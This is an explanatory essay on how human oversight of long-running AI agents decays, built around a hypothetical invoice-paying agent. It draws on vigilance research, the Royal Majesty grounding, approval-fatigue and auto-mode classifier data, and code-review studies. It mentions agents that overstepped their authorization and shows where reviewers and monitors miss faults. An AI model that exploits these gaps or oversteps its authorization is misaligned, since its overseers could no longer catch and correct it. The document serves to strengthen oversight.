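# Oversight of long-running AI agents after their human operators stop paying attention

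## How a running agent comes to have no one watching it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. It is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The model receives a goal and a list of available tools, and its output names a tool and how to use it. Ordinary software then performs the action and passes the result back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the work is finished or something interrupts it. Unlike a chatbot that drafts a letter for a person to send, an agent can send the letter itself.

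Two roles matter for oversight. The operator directs and watches an agent from day to day. The owner is the person or body that answers for the agent and may change or stop it. Often one person fills both roles without anyone having decided this. Safeguards such as payment approvals and alerts work only if somebody is there to respond to them, and an agent can now keep running after its operator has lost interest or left the job.

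In a hypothetical small firm, one employee set up an agent to handle supplier invoices. Every hour it reads new invoices, compares them with the firm's orders and pays the ones that match. It can also email suppliers to query a bill or tell them a payment is on its way. It makes about 20 payments a day, including weekends, averaging 200 euros each, so about 4,000 euros leave the firm's account every day. The employee is the agent's operator and, because nobody at the firm ever discussed who should own it, also its owner in practice.

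### One long job, or many short wakings

*Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) separates three things engineers mean by "long-running": a task with many dependent steps, a process that runs for hours or days, and an agent whose identity and memory outlast any one task. The first tests the model's ability, while the other two determine how long the agent keeps acting and so how long somebody has to watch it.

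A continuous job starts with a goal and runs until it is done. Osmani cites internal tests at the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude wrote code for more than 30 hours, and one run produced a workplace chat application of 11,000 lines. Such a job is still a chain of shorter sessions, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Developers work around this limit by storing the memory outside the model. In a simple version called the Ralph loop, a short script picks the next unfinished task from a list, gives the model that task and notes from earlier rounds, tests the result, adds a line to the notes and starts again. The job ends when the list is empty. Its operator is most likely to be away overnight or over a weekend.

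The invoice agent belongs to the other kind, which sleeps and wakes. Cloudflare runs a platform where developers rent computing to host their software, and it writes in *Long-running agents* that such an agent "exists continuously but runs intermittently". The agent goes dormant after about two minutes with nothing to do. It can be woken by a scheduled alarm, an incoming email, a web request, a person opening its dashboard or a call from another agent. The platform then loads the agent's saved records and passes it the event, after which the agent can go dormant again. If the platform restarts, anything held only in working memory is lost, but the saved records and the schedule survive, so after a crash the agent starts again at the next event.

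Customers pay for that durability, but it also removes several of the accidents that used to draw attention to forgotten software. A crash no longer ends the agent. A dormant agent uses no computing time, so its bill may be too small for an accountant to question. Someone has to end the agent deliberately, which Cloudflare's sample code does by cancelling each schedule and then permanently deleting the agent and its data. For an agent that might be needed again, Cloudflare suggests marking it complete and letting it hibernate, since that costs nothing. If the person who does this forgets to cancel the schedules, the agent will wake again.

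### How much an agent can do alone

The best-known measure of progress is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR pays professionals to attempt a set of mostly software tasks and times them. It then runs an agent on the same tasks, fits a curve of the agent's success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. In March 2025, leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had time horizons of around 50 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running chart of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable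 with its current tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

A horizon of 16 hours measures how difficult a task is, using human time as the unit. METR rejects reading it as how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 16 hours might take an agent only a few.

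An agent can also run for a year without a long time horizon if its work consists of short, separate tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because anyone could split the work up. The invoice agent makes about 7,300 payments a year, and each would take a bookkeeper a few minutes, so by METR's rule its work is a few-minute task repeated. The agent does need to be reliable, and a time horizon at 50% success doesn't measure that. If it got 99 payments in 100 right, it would still get one wrong every five days on average. METR publishes no horizon at 99% success, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

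Sources disagree on how far the benchmark carries over to ordinary work. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents finish only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They do much better at checking on training runs, but fail three quarters of the harder coding tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the horizon at 80% success are 33 times as long as the horizon supported by OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as the one supported by Google's. His ratios depend on converting a separate capability index into METR's units, and critics have objected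 to the choice of index. METR's own estimates are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The disagreement between the optimistic figures and Naam's matters less for planning oversight than for forecasting. On either set of figures, people have good reason to give agents hours of work and walk away, and the agents fail often enough that someone needs to be able to notice. OpenAI's researchers often run several sessions at once, so each agent gets only part of one person's attention.

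### A program left alone repeats itself, an agent does not

Suppose the firm had instead bought an ordinary script that checks new invoices against a list of approved suppliers every hour and pays each one to the account number on file. Its programmer can predict what it will do with any invoice because the rule is in the code. The script may well have a fault, such as paying twice when a supplier sends the same invoice twice. But it will make the same mistake every time, so whoever finds one double payment knows how to look for the rest.

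Now a supplier emails to say that its bank details have changed. The script has no rule for this, so it keeps paying the old account. The agent reads the email and might ask for confirmation, hold the payment, change the account number on file, or immediately transfer the money to the new account because the email called the matter urgent. Nobody chose among these responses when the employee set up the agent. The same model could also respond differently next month to a slightly reworded email.

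An agent that resumes with an empty memory has to rebuild its understanding of the job from storage. Cloudflare describes three ways to do this: replay the whole conversation, read a short summary written before the agent went dormant, or consult a saved plan. All three feed the model's earlier output back to it as input. If the agent changed the account number at ten o'clock, at eleven it treats the new number as the number on file. Osmani describes a slower version of this problem, in which a goal loses its original meaning as it is summarized again and again. An agent can therefore move far from what its operator wanted without anyone changing the code, though it would take records of real incidents to show how often this happens.

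A script that meets something unexpected usually stops with an error, which prompts someone to look. An agent with a plan can instead revise the remaining steps when one of them fails. Cloudflare lists this among the advantages of planning, and it is an advantage while an operator reads the revised plan. With no operator, the agent makes another decision unsupervised when a fault occurs that would have stopped a script.

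The agent and the script differ in degree. If the bank's software let the invoice agent pay only accounts on a fixed list, and only up to a fixed sum, the agent would behave much more like the script. Few people restrict an agent this much, because the point of using one is to handle cases that nobody foresaw.

### Four kinds of absence

Operator absence is any period in which nobody would notice and correct a serious fault in the agent in time, even if someone is nominally in charge. An employee's holiday doesn't count if a colleague would catch and correct the fault, but a week the employee spends at their desk can count if nobody is checking the agent.

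By this standard, even a well-run invoice agent is unwatched much of the time. It runs 168 times a week, and only about 40 of those runs fall within a 40-hour working week. If a fault starts at five on Friday afternoon and nobody looks until nine on Monday, the agent pays out about 10,700 euros in those 64 hours. Monday is "in time" only if the bank can still recover the money.

Absences differ in what they leave working:

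| Kind of absence | Alerts | Passwords | Payment | Legal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present but not checking | Arrive, but get little or no attention | Work | Continues | Unchanged, and someone is there to act on it |
| Temporarily unreachable | Arrive and wait | Work, but perhaps only from one person's phone | Continues | Unchanged |
| Moved on without a handover | Go to a closed or unread mailbox | The agent's own still work; the operator's may not | Continues from the firm's account | Stays with the firm, but no individual has the job |
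| Gone for good | Reach nobody | May be lost | Continues until a card expires or a bank blocks the account | Depends on local law; may fall to an estate, a liquidator or the surviving firm |

An operator who is present but not checking is the hardest to detect from outside, because every step of the oversight process still takes place. The employee logs in each morning, sees a column of completed payments and closes the window. If the agent asks for approval, the employee gives it without scrutinizing the request. Research on automation complacency, in which people check a system less because they have come to expect it to work, suggests that this is common among conscientious people too.

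When an operator is temporarily unreachable, through illness or a long flight, the agent's requests go unanswered. Osmani describes approval systems in which a request gets buried among other notifications and the agent resumes later, after circumstances have changed. For example, the supplier may have withdrawn the invoice, or someone may have paid it by hand. The firm's director has the authority to step in, but may not know where the agent runs, or may find that the login needs a code from the employee's phone. Such absences usually end on their own, but nobody can be sure of that at the start, because an unanswered message looks the same whether the operator is in hospital or has left the company.

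An agent can lose its operator when an employee changes jobs without handing it over. The firm rightly closes the employee's email account on their last day, and the agent's alerts begin to bounce. Whether the agent keeps running depends on whose credentials it uses, which probably nobody wrote down. If it was using the employee's login, it loses access and stops, perhaps halfway through a batch of payments. If it has its own credentials, it carries on. The former employee may remember exactly how it works but no longer has any authority over it, and the firm, which does, may not know it exists. Unless someone else takes it on, it is now an orphaned agent, one that still runs, or still holds working credentials, but has no owner.

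An operator may be gone for good because they have died or because the organisation behind the agent no longer exists. If an employee who ran the agent dies, the firm can still ask its bank and hosting company for help, though this takes time and paperwork. If a sole trader dies, the executor may first learn of the agent from a bank statement. The executor may then have to persuade the hosting company to shut down an account they cannot log into. Meanwhile, the agent keeps paying invoices every hour as long as there is money in the bank account.

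## Estimating how long a person will keep watching

An operator can stop watching an agent without leaving the desk. Attention fades during a single long watch, and rest restores it. People also watch a machine less as they learn, over many uses, that they rarely need to intervene, and rest doesn't reverse that decline. The operator of an agent that runs for months has plenty of time to learn this.

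### The first half hour

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to care, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in regular steps and respond whenever it jumped a double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies Press review written with tank crews in mind, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, it was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

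Much of the decline comes from people becoming less willing to report a signal. Researchers distinguish this willingness from the ability to tell a signal from its background, and in many experiments only the willingness fell. People had learned that signals were rare, so they wanted stronger evidence before they responded. Someone who has looked through 2,000 good payments may likewise need a bad one to look very odd before flagging it.

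People also miss more signals when more harmless events go past each minute, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. This counts against giving an operator a fast-scrolling log of everything an agent does. Results for more complicated displays are mixed. In some experiments, people watched up to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline in detection, but they missed signals throughout.

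These findings apply most directly to someone who watches an agent as it works. The invoice agent's operator checks it only once a day, so fatigue is a smaller problem than what the operator has come to expect.

### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described what the half-hour limit implies for chemical plants and aircraft. If even a highly motivated person cannot watch for a rare fault for longer than about half an hour, an automatic alarm has to do the watching, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers had traditionally made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

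She argues more broadly that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest. The operator loses the easy work that used to provide practice but still has to handle emergencies, which need the most skill. Plant operators who ran a process by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone called in by an alarm hasn't had that preparation. Similarly, a bookkeeper who paid the invoices by hand would know each supplier's habits, which a successor couldn't learn from seeing only completed payments.

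A company installs a machine because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge thought the person could at most judge whether the results looked acceptable. A payment to a fraudster can look acceptable if it has the right amount and supplier name.

She also warned that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to recover. She advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". An agent that works around a failed step and carries on hides the failure instead.

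### The 1993 experiment

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and her knowledge of industry. Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence of how automation complacency affects performance. Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the procedure in a report on 24 people.

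Each person had three tasks on one screen. In the two manual tasks, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window and moved fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level. In the third, they watched four temperature and pressure gauges. A pointer shifted away from its normal position 16 times every ten minutes, and software caught and corrected most of these malfunctions. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the manual tasks, but also warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

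For half the participants, the software caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14, which left two for the person to catch, or nine, which left seven. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next.

The groups performed about equally well in the first block. From the second block on, the people with variable software caught significantly more of the malfunctions the software missed. After the fourth block they were catching more than 80%, while the people with constant software still caught few. The experimenters then switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The group that had used constant software improved, but still caught fewer malfunctions than the other group.

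It made no significant difference whether the software with constant reliability caught 14 malfunctions or nine. People stopped looking because the software behaved consistently, even when it was consistently mediocre. But in the 1993 paper, when monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability varied. They became complacent when other work competed for their attention, as it normally does for anyone who delegates a job to an agent in order to do something else.

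Conditions in the experiment were still very different from those in an office. Its best software missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, whereas an invoice agent that gets 99 payments in 100 right makes one mistake every five days. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also be a problem with software that was 99% reliable or better, but they didn't test any software that reliable.

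In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Experts and novices also showed automation bias, which means following an automated aid's wrong advice or doing nothing because it gave no warning. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias. A firm therefore achieves very little by telling its employee to check the payments carefully. The people in the flight simulator had already been told that the software would miss things.

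### More than 30 hours off course

The passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. As the ship set out, the navigator compared the GPS with Loran-C, a separate radio-based system, and the two agreed to within about a mile. The GPS antenna cable later came loose, about 52 minutes after departure according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

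Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading with no allowance for wind or current. It chirped for one second and then displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a screen three inches high. It could have triggered a separate alarm, but nobody had connected one. The autopilot was not programmed to recognise the change either. It had an alarm for when the GPS receiver's position and its own dead-reckoned position were more than 200 metres apart, but both positions now came from the same kind of calculation, so they agreed.

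The wind and sea pushed the ship off its track for more than 30 hours. The three officers who shared the watches plotted its position every hour using the GPS. They all knew what "DR" meant but testified that they had not seen it. The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS with the Loran-C at five and six o'clock on the second evening and found their positions about a mile apart. His account is hard to reconcile with the error of at least 15 miles that the captain discovered that night.

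At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The glare of the sunset kept him from confirming it by eye, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the buoy. The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light to him, and then several high red lights, on a side of the ship where Nantucket's radio towers would not normally be visible from the shipping lanes. He acknowledged the reports and did nothing. When the captain asked whether he had seen the next buoy, he said yes, although he had not. The GPS showed the ship on track, and he thought the radar might have failed to pick the buoy up. Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead. The ship ran aground at 22:25, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage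 and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The captain had gone to the bridge several times that evening to check the ship's progress. Each time he looked at the chart and at a map on the radar screen. Both depended on the same GPS receiver, so even careful checks could not have revealed the fault. The invoice agent's operator could make the same mistake by comparing payments with a supplier record that the agent has altered.

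The NTSB included the officers' overreliance on automation in the probable cause. It also blamed the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs, the cruise line's training, and the design of the bridge system and its operating procedures.

A much shorter lapse can be fatal. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety operator, who was behind the wheel to take over if the system failed, had been looking at a phone. In the flight simulator, people whose only task was to watch the gauges did well. The Tempe operator's main job was also to watch, but someone who does that for hours, day after day, may find something else to do.

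### Whether it is reasonable to look less often

Calling someone complacent implies blame. A person with other work should check a system that fails once a year less often than one that fails every hour, and will sometimes miss a fault as a result. Critics of the term argue that nobody should call this complacency without first working out how often the person should have checked.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts that calculation for a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the ideal. But they became more efficient over time, which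 one would not expect if complacency were the cause.

Checking can quickly come to seem pointless when an agent makes few mistakes. Suppose the invoice agent gets 999 payments in 1,000 right, and checking one properly takes three minutes. Checking all 20 of a day's payments takes an hour and turns up about one error every 50 days. If the employee's time costs 40 euros an hour, the firm spends 2,000 euros to find one bad payment of about 200 euros, so it saves money when the employee quietly no longer checks every payment.

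The calculation changes if a fault persists. Suppose that each day the agent has a 1 in 500 chance of starting to send every payment to the wrong account, which costs 4,000 euros a day until somebody notices. A 15-minute check of the account numbers would reveal the fault and costs 10 euros. If the employee checks every T days, the checks cost 10/T euros a day. A fault will run for an average of T/2 days before the next check, so the expected loss is 1/500 × 4,000 × T/2, or 4T euros a day. The total is lowest when the two amounts are equal, which happens when T is about 1.6 days. If the agent became 100 times less likely to fail in this way, the best interval would grow only tenfold, to about 16 days, so on these assumptions it is reasonable to check less often but never to stop.

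However, an employee who checks every 1.6 days would make about 300 checks on average before finding a fault. Each check takes a quarter of an hour of the employee's time, while the firm would bear the loss from a fault. The employee also can't know that the daily chance of a fault is 1 in 500. If it were 1 in 100, the agent would still run for 60 days without a fault more than half the time, but the best interval between checks would be well under a day. A sensible person could therefore relax after two good months even though the agent needs checking more than once a day.

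The critics have a point about blame. A planner doesn't need to decide whether the employee is lazy or sensible, because the firm may end up with nobody watching in either case.

### What helps people keep looking

There is good evidence that shorter watches reduce fatigue. In Mackworth's research, a break after the first half hour restored performance. National Academies Press describes a simulated sentry duty in which soldiers became slower to spot targets over three hours, and the researchers recommended limiting the duty to an hour or less. Rotation does less to correct a mistaken belief that everyone shares. The Royal Majesty changed its watch officer every four hours, and each new officer trusted the same receiver.

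*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) nevertheless recommends rotating the people who oversee AI agents and adding deliberate friction, meaning points where the software slows people down and makes them think. It is a position paper and argues mainly from older research on automation.

Teams detected more than individuals in several experiments, but they did no better in others and did worse in at least one. In one study, a companion improved a watcher's performance only if the companion could see how well the watcher was doing. If the invoice firm appoints a second checker, that person should probably see what the first one caught and missed.

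Planting faults can make checking feel worthwhile again. In laboratory tasks, people detect a larger share of signals when signals are frequent, and those who train with frequent signals keep doing better after the signals become rare. Telling people what they caught and missed also helps. A manager could add a few fake bad payments to the list an employee reviews, then reveal them afterwards. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Fake entries in a review list don't change the agent itself, which may avoid the problem, but we can't tell from experiments with flashes and dials. Someone also has to keep planting the faults, and they can lose interest too.

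Another approach is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman and colleagues tried this in a separate experiment with 24 people, 18 of whom had one of their three tasks automated for the middle ten minutes of each half-hour session. Automating a task generally helped people with the other two, although the benefit shrank with practice, and they showed no lasting loss of performance when they took the task back. But they reported noticing only 25% to 50% of the small deviations the experimenters had built into the automated tasks, depending on the task. The experiment suggests that short periods of automation do little harm to manual performance, but it didn't test whether regularly doing the task by hand makes people better at catching failures. Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift to preserve their skill. The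 invoice firm could have its employee pay one day's bills by hand each month, which would at least keep someone familiar with the suppliers.

The strongest result of the 1993 experiment was that people stayed alert when the software's reliability kept changing. It is also the hardest result to use, because no firm would regularly make its agent less reliable to keep an employee alert.

### After weeks without a fault

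Any figure for an operator's attention in the third month is a guess, for two reasons. First, none of these experiments followed people for weeks, and the flight simulator sessions added up to two hours per person. Second, the findings don't transfer directly to office work, according to Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025). In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, they reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* to see what they might imply for automated office work, and cautioned that most research of this kind concerns people controlling complex technical systems, often in emergencies.

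The estimate should be pessimistic. A planner can count on about half an hour of live watching at a time. If an agent has run for weeks without a visible fault and its operator has other work, the safest assumption is that the operator has nearly stopped checking it voluntarily, even if they still open the page every morning. The exception is when someone has recently tested whether the operator still checks.

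The planner can use that assumption to estimate how much money a fault would lose. Suppose the employee looks at the payments every day, but each look has only a 1 in 3 chance of catching a fault. A fault that diverts every payment will then last two and a half days on average and cost about 10,000 euros. If the chance is 1 in 10, it will last nine and a half days and cost 38,000. If the firm could not afford the larger loss, it should have the bank cap what the agent can pay out, because reminding the employee to be careful is unlikely to reduce the loss enough.

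## Checking whether people still review an agent's work

A planner can use evidence to judge whether an operator has stopped checking. Coding agent software logs each approval and interruption, so the companies that make it have records of how people supervise the agents. Researchers have also planted mistakes in agents' work and counted how many reviewers noticed.

### More freedom and more interruptions

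In early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission before each action by default. Users could choose other settings, including full auto-approval, which let the agent act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 used it in over 40% of sessions. But experience also came with more interruptions. People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

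Anthropic thinks people changed how they supervise agents but did not necessarily supervise them less. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Few interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

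The technology news site The Decoder read the same data less favourably, noting that experienced users gave the agent more freedom but didn't intervene much more often. Even at the higher rate, 91% of turns ran without interruption, and nobody can tell from the logs whether the user was reading along. Interruptions also aren't always corrections. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had enough help to continue alone.

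Counting interruptions per turn may also hide a decline in review. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a prompt from someone who seemed new to a task set off about five actions, and a prompt from an expert about 12. Interrupting 5% of five-action turns means one interruption per 100 actions, while interrupting 9% of 12-action turns means one per 133. This comparison is only suggestive, because expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but people could interrupt more turns while checking a smaller share of the agent's actions.

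Both readings fit the data, which have other limits too. They come from one company's product, and programmers can test an agent's output more easily than most people can. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs, which need more input. The figures cover only interactive sessions, with a person at the keyboard, so they would not include an agent that runs on a schedule to pay invoices. Anthropic's separate data on agents built by its customers are a little closer to that case. Claude identified some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, but it sometimes did so where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

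OpenAI more recently reported that, over six months in 2026, its researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. So researchers were still involved in long tasks, and the agents often needed them. But the figure leaves out failed tasks, including any that failed because nobody was looking. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Even if its staff had done nothing but watch agents, each hour of agent work would have had about 20 minutes of somebody's attention.

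### Approval fatigue

People who get a steady stream of permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a figure of 97%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself that users have stopped reviewing requests, since most requests were for harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also have approved. It looks worse given that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Plans are rarer than permission requests and concern what the user wants. Many users had also found ways to avoid permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely.

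To test attention directly, Anthropic then paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

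The same commands went to auto mode, which replaces the human approver with a second AI model, a classifier that judges risky actions before they happen. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It blocked 89% of the commands. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user to decide.

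Anthropic sells the product and used the study to justify making auto mode the default, so it is reasonable to ask how fair the comparison was. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may have made them careless. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which should have helped the testers as much as the classifier. The classifier did less well on harder material. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, it missed 17%, mostly because it mistook something the user had said earlier for permission. Even so, these problems can't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, and clicking through requests gave very little protection.

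The same thing seems to happen over months in code review, where a person normally has to read and approve any change an agent proposes to a shared program. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 such reviews. Between reviewers' least and most experienced stages, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the effort they put into comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Better agents could explain some of this, but approvals rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date, and the proposed changes had not become smaller. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period.

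### Missing a mistake with confidence

A reviewer who receives a permission request at least knows there is a decision to make. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent instead presents finished work that seems to be in order. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent whose output the experimenters controlled. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

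Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

Participants rarely skipped the review, and in 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than run the required checks. Often they did the wrong thing, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 tasks they tested something specific to the job, and in 35 of those their tests produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 of those 35 tasks and fixed the defect in 26. Two other defects were fixed in other ways.

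In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the fault, because the balance should be zero. A test with a cancelled charge would look thorough but miss the fault. The operator of the invoice agent could similarly compare every amount carefully with the order and still miss that the agent is paying the right amounts into the wrong account.

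A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a single correct task came in between. The groups were very small, with 12 people in the first and six in the second, and the tasks varied a great deal in difficulty. The difference survived an adjustment for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive rather than conclusive. Across all silent defects, participants did about as well before a visible failure as after one. A planner shouldn't rely on the 9% figure, or expect a failure last month to keep people alert now.

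Feedback seemed more useful. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, their success with silent defects rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. They didn't check more often in the second round, but more of them recognised the defect. Some of the gain may have come from practice. Their confidence barely changed, whether they were right or wrong. Knowing the subject also seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

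The study lasted one session, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant. Someone responsible for real payments might try harder, but they might also become complacent after weeks of correct payments.

### Whether overseeing weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's point about lost practice to AI agents. They argue that the longer people oversee an agent, the more they lose both their attention and their ability to judge its work.

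They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat users' approval as a sign of success and train later versions of a system on it. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour confident, simplified summaries, which are harder to review properly. The next reviewers then approve even more readily, and the developer records rising satisfaction.

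An employer could adopt several of the paper's remedies without new software. Reviewers can write down their own decision before they see the agent's, or state the assumption behind an important approval. Managers can drop output targets that penalise careful checking and give the review to someone who gains nothing from a quick approval. The invoice firm doesn't follow that last remedy, because the employee who checks the agent is also the one whose work it saves. Other remedies need the developer's help, such as having the agent present a finished batch of related actions instead of asking about each one.

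The evidence that attention declines is stronger than the evidence that skill declines. Some of the evidence on skill comes from people who wrote essays or learned new subjects with AI, not from people who supervised agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than people who seldom did, but the study had 36 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect.

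Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved between rounds, which gives the objection some support. But they improved after the experimenters had told them how they did, and an operator who misses a bad payment may never find out.

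Anthropic's study of testers raises a harder problem for Mitchell and colleagues. If an automatic check stops 89% of dangerous commands and people stop 13.6%, a company might do better to remove people from step-by-step approval than to rest, train and monitor them so they can keep doing it. People could then concentrate on reviewing plans, which they do reject. This argument is convincing for routine approvals, and Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks for anything that needs no human judgment.

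Auto mode doesn't remove the need for reviewers. It checks for actions that are destructive or that the user didn't authorise, not for silent defects in code. Reviewers have less to do, but the work that remains is harder. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Telling real review from nominal review

An approval button doesn't provide real oversight if nobody has a practical way to use it well. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh say a reviewer needs to know what the system can and can't do, see its actions, have control over it, and be able to intervene in time. (Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, so the two works aren't independent.) They describe a system of five agents that had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east.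 The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer the question, and the log ran to 7,230 words. A reviewer who is handed a log like that every day has no practical way to review the agents' work.

Before anyone measures a reviewer's work, they should check that the job is possible. The invoice firm's employee needs to see each account number next to the one the firm used last time, be able to hold a payment before it leaves the bank, and have enough time to check. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more than people can review. It recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. Above that load, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Properly checking one invoice agent's payments takes an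 hour a day, so checking eight agents would take the whole working day.

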